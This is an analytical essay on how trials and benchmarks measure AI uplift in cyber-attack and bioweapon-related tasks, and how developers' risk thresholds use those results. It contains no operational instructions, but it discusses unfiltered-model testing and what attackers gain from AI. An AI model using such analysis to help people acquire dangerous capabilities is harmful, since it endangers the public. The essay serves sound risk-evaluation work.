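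On the harder exercises, the gap between people with 2025 chatbots and the 2026 agent was therefore nearly as large as possible. But RAND changed two things at once, because the agent could act on its own and used newer models. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do these tasks, although their summary reports no test with novices. That seems likely for exercises like these because the prompts were simple. One agent had an unfair advantage because it found and used progress that a different model had left on the target system. The exercises also had no defenders who might have noticed an intruder.

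### People and agents with the same models

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compares people and agents that used the same models on puzzles from a university capture-the-flag competition. In such a competition, teams solve security puzzles on systems built for the purpose, and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. The researchers gave 41 of the 95 competitors an assistant based on three Claude models. They also ran four agent systems, each with all three models, on the same 17 new puzzles.

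The best agent solved 12 of the puzzles and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours, while the human teams had 24. The agent could make up to three attempts at each puzzle.

Before the competition, most participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole puzzle and ask the assistant to solve it. When it suggested a command, the typical participant sent back the computer's output 23 seconds later, and participants rejected fewer than 1 percent of its suggestions. The puzzles' author, who reviewed some of the conversations, thought these users were acting as little more than an interface between the model and the computer, a job that an agent does faster.

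A novice in this position still adds some errors. Users with more AI experience succeeded in 62 percent of their tasks, compared with 27 percent for those with less. Some of the weakest teams kept resubmitting the whole puzzle in the same conversation, hoping for a better answer, and this worked only 13 percent of the time. Users could always tell when an attempt had failed, because no flag appeared, but this didn't show them what to do differently.

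Tang and colleagues conclude that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. Of the participants with little security expertise but a lot of AI experience, 64 percent achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85 percent of those with neither solved at most one puzzle. However, the researchers measured AI experience by asking how many security puzzles people had previously solved with AI, so those with more AI experience had also practised security, and the two skills are hard to separate. The competition also had no randomly assigned control group, so it can't show how much the assistant helped.

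The agents' results depended heavily on the software built around the model. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one system solved 12 puzzles and another solved 3. With the much weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, no system solved more than 3. A prediction that novices will approach the score a model gets alone therefore has to specify the agent as well as the model. Novices with a poor agent might do worse than a skilled person using a chat interface.

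### Where skill still makes a difference

The best agent in the competition did better with expert help. When its developers gave it occasional hints on the five puzzles it had failed, it solved two of them, which raised its score to 5,700, enough for first place. In one case, the agent had kept trying to open a program that needed a screen on a machine without one, and had treated the error messages as a technical fault to repair. A person with relevant experience told it to study the program without opening it.

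A novice might have noticed that the agent was stuck, but would probably not have known what to suggest. Two extra solutions are weak evidence of how much expertise adds, because the developers did not check whether the agent would have solved the same puzzles in another attempt without hints. Nobody measured what the developers could have done without the agent.

A larger set of results suggests that experts can gain more from agents than beginners do. Hack The Box, a company that runs security competitions, compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that did not. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. This seems to contradict RAND's finding of a larger uplift for novices, but the Hack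 The Box teams chose whether to use agents, and the elite teams that did may have been unusually good or may have built better agents. RAND assigned people at random but tested chatbots. No public security trial appears to have randomly assigned both novices and experts to work with or without an agent.

Expert review also seems to help in data analysis. Live Science describes a study in which models planned and wrote code for 293 tasks from published biomedical research and got fewer than 40 percent right. When the model first wrote a plan and a human researcher reviewed it before coding began, accuracy rose to 74 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from writing the plan, but a reviewer can also catch a poor choice of method, which running the code would not reveal.

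In a security competition, even a novice can tell from the flag whether the work is finished. Most data analysis has no such signal. The best model-written program for predicting early preterm birth ran without an error and scored 0.59, while the best human team, with some additional data, had reached 0.92. A novice given the model's program would have had no reason to think a much better one was possible.

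## How results become judgements of risk

The large AI companies have published policies that define levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level requires. Someone still has to judge from the available scores whether a model has reached a level. The companies define some levels by what a person could do with the model's help and others by what the model could do alone, so a test that suits one level may provide little evidence about another.

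### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a threat "without human intervention" when connected to equipment.

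In computer security, both levels mainly concern automation, so the user's skill hardly matters for either. A model can reach High by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack when given a high-level goal.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic says quantify risk across all its deployed models. The policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

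CB-2 concerns new weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the definition used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the threshold now, a model has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. This change, which Anthropic calls a clarification, affects which test is most relevant. It used to be a comparison of expert teams with and without the model, but now it is a comparison between specialists and people who have the model instead of specialists. Anthropic's crop exercise came close to this, except that the specialists had the model too.

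Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the user by resources instead of skill. A model reaches the company's critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A lower level covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Expected harm depends on how many people try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, but a trial can help estimate only how often they succeed.

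| Threshold | Who does the work | Most relevant score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Novice with the model | Novices' uplift over the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Expert with the model, or the model alone | Experts' uplift on new work, or the model-alone score on the whole process |
| OpenAI, High and Critical, security | Mainly the model alone | Model-alone score against defended targets |
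| Anthropic, CB-1 | Person with a basic technical background | Uplift for such people |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Model in place of top specialists | Non-specialists with the model, compared with specialists |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Person or group with low to medium resources | Uplift for such groups, converted into expected harm |

None of these definitions specifies how many users must succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the High level could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. If the figure were 0.01 percent, or one novice in 10,000, a trial would need about 30,000 people using the model to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one success.

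### The evidence behind recent decisions

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets "indicative thresholds" for them in advance. It may then add "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies, before an internal advisory group weighs all the evidence. A test of the model alone can therefore be the main evidence about a threshold that concerns novices.

In *ChatGPT agent*, a system card from July 2025, OpenAI treated the product as High in biology while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It used similar reasoning for computer security in August 2026, when it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. The evidence fitted the threshold better in security, because the Critical level there concerns what a model can do alone.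 The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that month, so these definitions may change.

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. One reason *CB Threat Models* gives is that the model can provide specific information that saves even experts substantial time. But CB-1 concerns people with basic training, and an expert may save time with advice that a novice couldn't carry out. The judgement may still be right, though it relies on inferring a benefit to novices from a benefit to experts, and the laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that inference.

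Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. These may combine test results with expert assessments and other information. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the CBRN domain as "information risks", which written tests can measure more directly than they can measure physical work.

Amazon researchers have tried to turn such definitions into criteria that a trial can test, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. For most domains, they set a minimum and maximum level of training for participants. One group wrote plans without the model, another used it from the start, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

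The model sometimes gave instructions that graders rated as equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological threats. Even within one study, then, a model's instructions can be rated highly without a confirmed uplift for the people using them. The study's design also measures help with new plans better than help with revisions. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day could have come from the extra day of work.

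Two developers could agree on the facts of a trial and still make opposite decisions because they set different burdens of proof. When a small trial finds no uplift, a developer that adds safeguards unless it can rule out a dangerous level of uplift will usually still add them, while one that waits for definitive evidence of uplift will rarely act.

### When a model beats experts but novices don't improve

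The clearest case is Active Site's trial, where models of the same generation as OpenAI's o3 did not significantly help novices complete the core laboratory tasks. o3 had earlier outscored most virologists on written questions.

One response is to give the trial priority over the virology questions, because only the trial measured people doing physical work. This assumes that the participants resembled the people who matter and that the trial could have detected a dangerous effect. The trial's low statistical power makes the second assumption doubtful. Suppose an assessor initially thought AI was equally likely to have a certain effect or none. The table shows how likely the assessor should still consider that effect after learning only that the difference was not statistically significant.

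| Supposed effect of AI on finishing | Chance the trial would miss it | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as likely | 85% | 50% | 47% |
| Double the odds | 64% | 50% | 40% |
| Triple the odds | 27% | 50% | 22% |

For the first row, the calculation is 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.95), where 0.95 is the chance of a non-significant result if AI has no effect. Slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it, which should lower these beliefs somewhat further. Even so, the trial is poor evidence against a modest uplift from mid-2025 models, though it is good evidence against a very large one.

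An assessor could instead treat the model's score when working alone as a warning of what users will soon achieve with it. This assumes that better skills or tools will let users match that score, and that the score measures the skill that matters. RAND's security exercises support the first assumption. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises with a 2025 chatbot, but within months an agent with newer models solved them all.

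The laboratory evidence supports this view less. The models in Active Site's trial gave some bad advice about DNA assembly. If they would have given some of the same advice to a more skilled user, then part of the difference between the benchmark and trial results came from the benchmark, and practice would not remove that part.

The remaining option is to draw no conclusion from either result until someone explains why they differ. This makes sense scientifically, but it assumes that the decision can wait or that the developer has a safe default in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* takes a similar position. It finds that existing evaluations are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, and that studies of physical work are probably necessary to answer sceptics. It nevertheless says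 Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stricter protections as a precaution.

When a model scores highly on its own, adding safeguards provisionally seems the most reasonable approach if they impose an acceptable burden and the possible harm is extreme. Trials can then show whether to keep them. But it would be a mistake to describe the provisional decision as a finding that novices can now do the work.

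### Do trials understate or overstate the risk?

People may get better at using a model after a trial ends. The heavier users in Active Site's trial were not clearly more successful, so there is little sign that a few more weeks of practice would have helped. Years of practice might help, but the security competition's results don't distinguish the effect of experience with AI from the effect of experience in security.

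There is stronger evidence that better tools can change the result, at least for tasks done on a computer, since RAND's agent changed it in the security exercises. No comparable agent can do a novice's lab work, but an agent could still help the novice with decisions such as which pieces of DNA to use, which many of Active Site's participants got wrong.

Trial results also go out of date. In his post for METR, Righetti, one of the researchers who ran the Active Site trial, notes that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The launches don't bias the estimate for the models tested, but applying that estimate to newer models is a problem because they no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

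Participants in trials get a laboratory and paid time to work, and they don't have to hide what they are doing. These are the usual reasons for thinking that trials overstate the risk. The conditions surely raise the number of people who succeed, but their effect on uplift is less obvious because the control group has the same advantages.

Some arithmetic shows why. Let r₀ be the chance that a person without AI manages to set up a laboratory, and r₁ the chance with AI. If p₀ and p₁ are the chances of then completing the work, the overall risk ratio is

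(r₁ ÷ r₀) × (p₁ ÷ p₀)

A trial that supplies the laboratory measures only how much AI raises success among people who already have one. If AI raises that success rate from 6 to 9 percent, but only one person in 20 can set up a laboratory with or without AI, overall success rises from 0.3 to 0.45 percent. The ratio is still 1.5, but the difference is 0.15 percentage points instead of 3. If AI also doubled the chance of setting up a laboratory, overall success would rise to 0.9 percent, three times the rate without AI, but the trial would still measure a ratio of 1.5. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* notes that physical access is a barrier, but not an absolute one.

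A need for secrecy would probably reduce what people get from a model. Someone hiding a harmful purpose might leave out context that the model needs, and might avoid a service that keeps records of conversations. Active Site's participants did not have to hide their purpose, and the researchers had removed the models' safety filters. Developers have good reason to test without filters. OpenAI, for example, wants to know how much a determined attacker could extract from a model, and treats even its own best attempt as a lower bound. But the result describes the model without its protections, and ordinary users of the public product should get less help with dangerous tasks as long as those protections work.

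Paying participants for their time could bias the measured uplift in either direction. Participants could attend 156 hours of sessions, far more than most people with jobs could spare in eight weeks. If AI mainly saves time, as it seemed to with cell culture, it could make a bigger difference to someone with only a few free evenings. But that person might give up long before AI could help.

The supplied laboratory and the paid time are good reasons to expect fewer successes outside a trial, but not to expect less uplift. The age of the models tested is the strongest reason to think a published trial understates what novices could do now.

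### What a trial costs and when the answer arrives

Righetti draws five lessons from the trial, and the first is that rigorous studies don't fit commercial release schedules. A company typically has a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. A team of four took more than a year to set up and run the trial.

Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about every six months to check the benchmarks that companies use for each release. Even then, a model released just after one trial had started would not be tested until the next, almost six months later. If that trial took eight weeks to run and about half a year to report, as the first such trial did, the results would arrive some 14 months after the model's release. Publishing preliminary results earlier would shorten the delay.

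Such a delay is tolerable only if the release can be at least partly reversed. After a worrying result, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model whose files people have already downloaded. For downloadable models, Righetti's schedule would be too late, and the company would have to base its decision mainly on tests done before release.

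Righetti thinks capable staff, especially people who can organise a trial like this one, are harder to find than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A trial large enough to detect a 1.4-fold effect would need about 2,600 people, which would cost $32 million at the first trial's average of roughly $12,400 per participant. The real figure should be well below that because, according to Righetti, most of the costs are fixed.

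He also points out that the trial covered only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work, and that studies of expert teams working on something new would be much harder to design. The trial also measured the models together with their users, so he considers trials at best "first among equals" as sources of evidence. He argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good safeguards take months to build.

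### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI | Difference |
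|---|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, all respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The virologists mainly overestimated how well novices would do in general. They don't seem to have overestimated AI's help much more than the superforecasters did, because the difference between their two medians was only slightly larger. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

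Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

This is a modest change for a result that surprised most of the respondents. Their answers to another question help to explain it. When they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 5 percent of people with AI finished, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3 percent. At 25 percent it was 0.7 percent, and at 50 percent it was 1.3 percent. These answers lie close to a straight line:

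outbreak risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × (share of people with AI who finish)

If nobody finished, the line would still give a risk of 0.2 percent. The respondents apparently attributed most of the present risk to things a trial of novices doesn't measure. These could include skilled attackers and laboratory accidents, since the question covered both accidental and deliberate releases.

The survey measured opinion, so it can't show that more successful novices would cause more outbreaks. The answers also aren't fully consistent. Before the trial, the median respondent expected 27 percent of people with AI to finish, but put the risk at only 0.3 percent. A jump to 25 percent in a single year may have seemed more alarming because it would suggest rapid progress. After seeing the results, respondents didn't expect such a jump, and predicted that 7 percent of people with AI would finish in a 2026 repeat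 and 11 percent in 2030.

### Are novices the right people to test?

Some biosecurity researchers object that trials of novices measure the wrong danger. People with training know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model first. By the time a trial shows that novices can do dangerous work, experts may have had similar help for years. Two past attacks lend this view some support. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had members with advanced scientific training, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher.

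However, novices far outnumber experts. If there are 1,000 novices for every expert, and the same share of each group wants to cause mass harm, raising novices' chance of success by 0.02 percentage points adds as many successful attackers as raising experts' chance by 20 points.

This is a strong argument for caring about novices, but no practical trial could detect a rise that small. A result of "no significant uplift" among 153 people is compatible with novices adding far more danger than experts or almost none.

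The calculation also assumes that every success is equally harmful and that each group is equally likely to try. An expert might cause more damage per attack, especially with something new. A novice who wants to carry out an attack may also spend years studying or recruit someone who already has. The most worrying users may be those between the two groups, who have enough training to work in a laboratory but a few gaps in their knowledge that a model could fill.

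Testing experts is better for early warning, and testing novices is better for estimating how widely a capability has spread. Developers' thresholds reflect both concerns. A serious weakness in the evidence is that there appears to be no public trial of how much AI helps experts with laboratory work.

### Studies that could separate the causes

A more informative study would give the same tasks to four groups: novices without AI, novices with AI, experts with AI, and the model alone. The invented scores below, out of 100, show three results that would look the same in a trial with only novices.

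| Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts with AI | Model alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 75 | Novices lack the knowledge to get or use the model's answers |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 75 | The interface or the time limit holds everyone back |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 25 | The model is weak, and experts make up for it |

Each explanation would lead to a different judgement of risk. Under the explanation in the first row, danger could rise quickly if agents or better prompting replaced the missing knowledge. Under the second, a better interface alone might make the model much more dangerous. Under the third, novices' results should stay near 20 until the model itself improves.

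The experts' score of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how they would score without AI. Experts also differ from one another more than novices do, which makes results from small groups of them unreliable. Both problems shrink if each expert works with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues' first ten novices did.

Laboratory work needs a substitute for the model-alone group. A skilled technician could carry out the model's plan exactly as written. If the technician succeeded where novices with the same plan failed, the novices would have lacked manual skill. If the technician failed too, the plan would be the more likely cause. RAND's researchers did something similar when they made an agent's design for a fluorescent protein, though they allowed themselves minor changes.

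Such a study would be too slow to repeat for every model, but evaluators could save the novices' questions and put them to each new model. Rodriguez and colleagues compared 2025 and 2026 models and found that the newer ones handled poorly written prompts much better, which suggests that this would be informative. Suppose that an old model gives a workable plan in response to 50 percent of novices' questions and a new model does so for 80 percent. If 40 percent of people with a workable plan succeed at the bench, the expected success rate rises from 20 to 32 percent.

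The forecast depends on the 40 percent staying the same, which only another trial could confirm. Recorded questions are most useful at the start of a conversation, because later questions depend on the old model's answers. A better model might have asked the novice for a photograph or a missing detail that nobody recorded. Evaluators would also have to keep the questions private, or a new model might be trained on them and score well without being better at helping novices.
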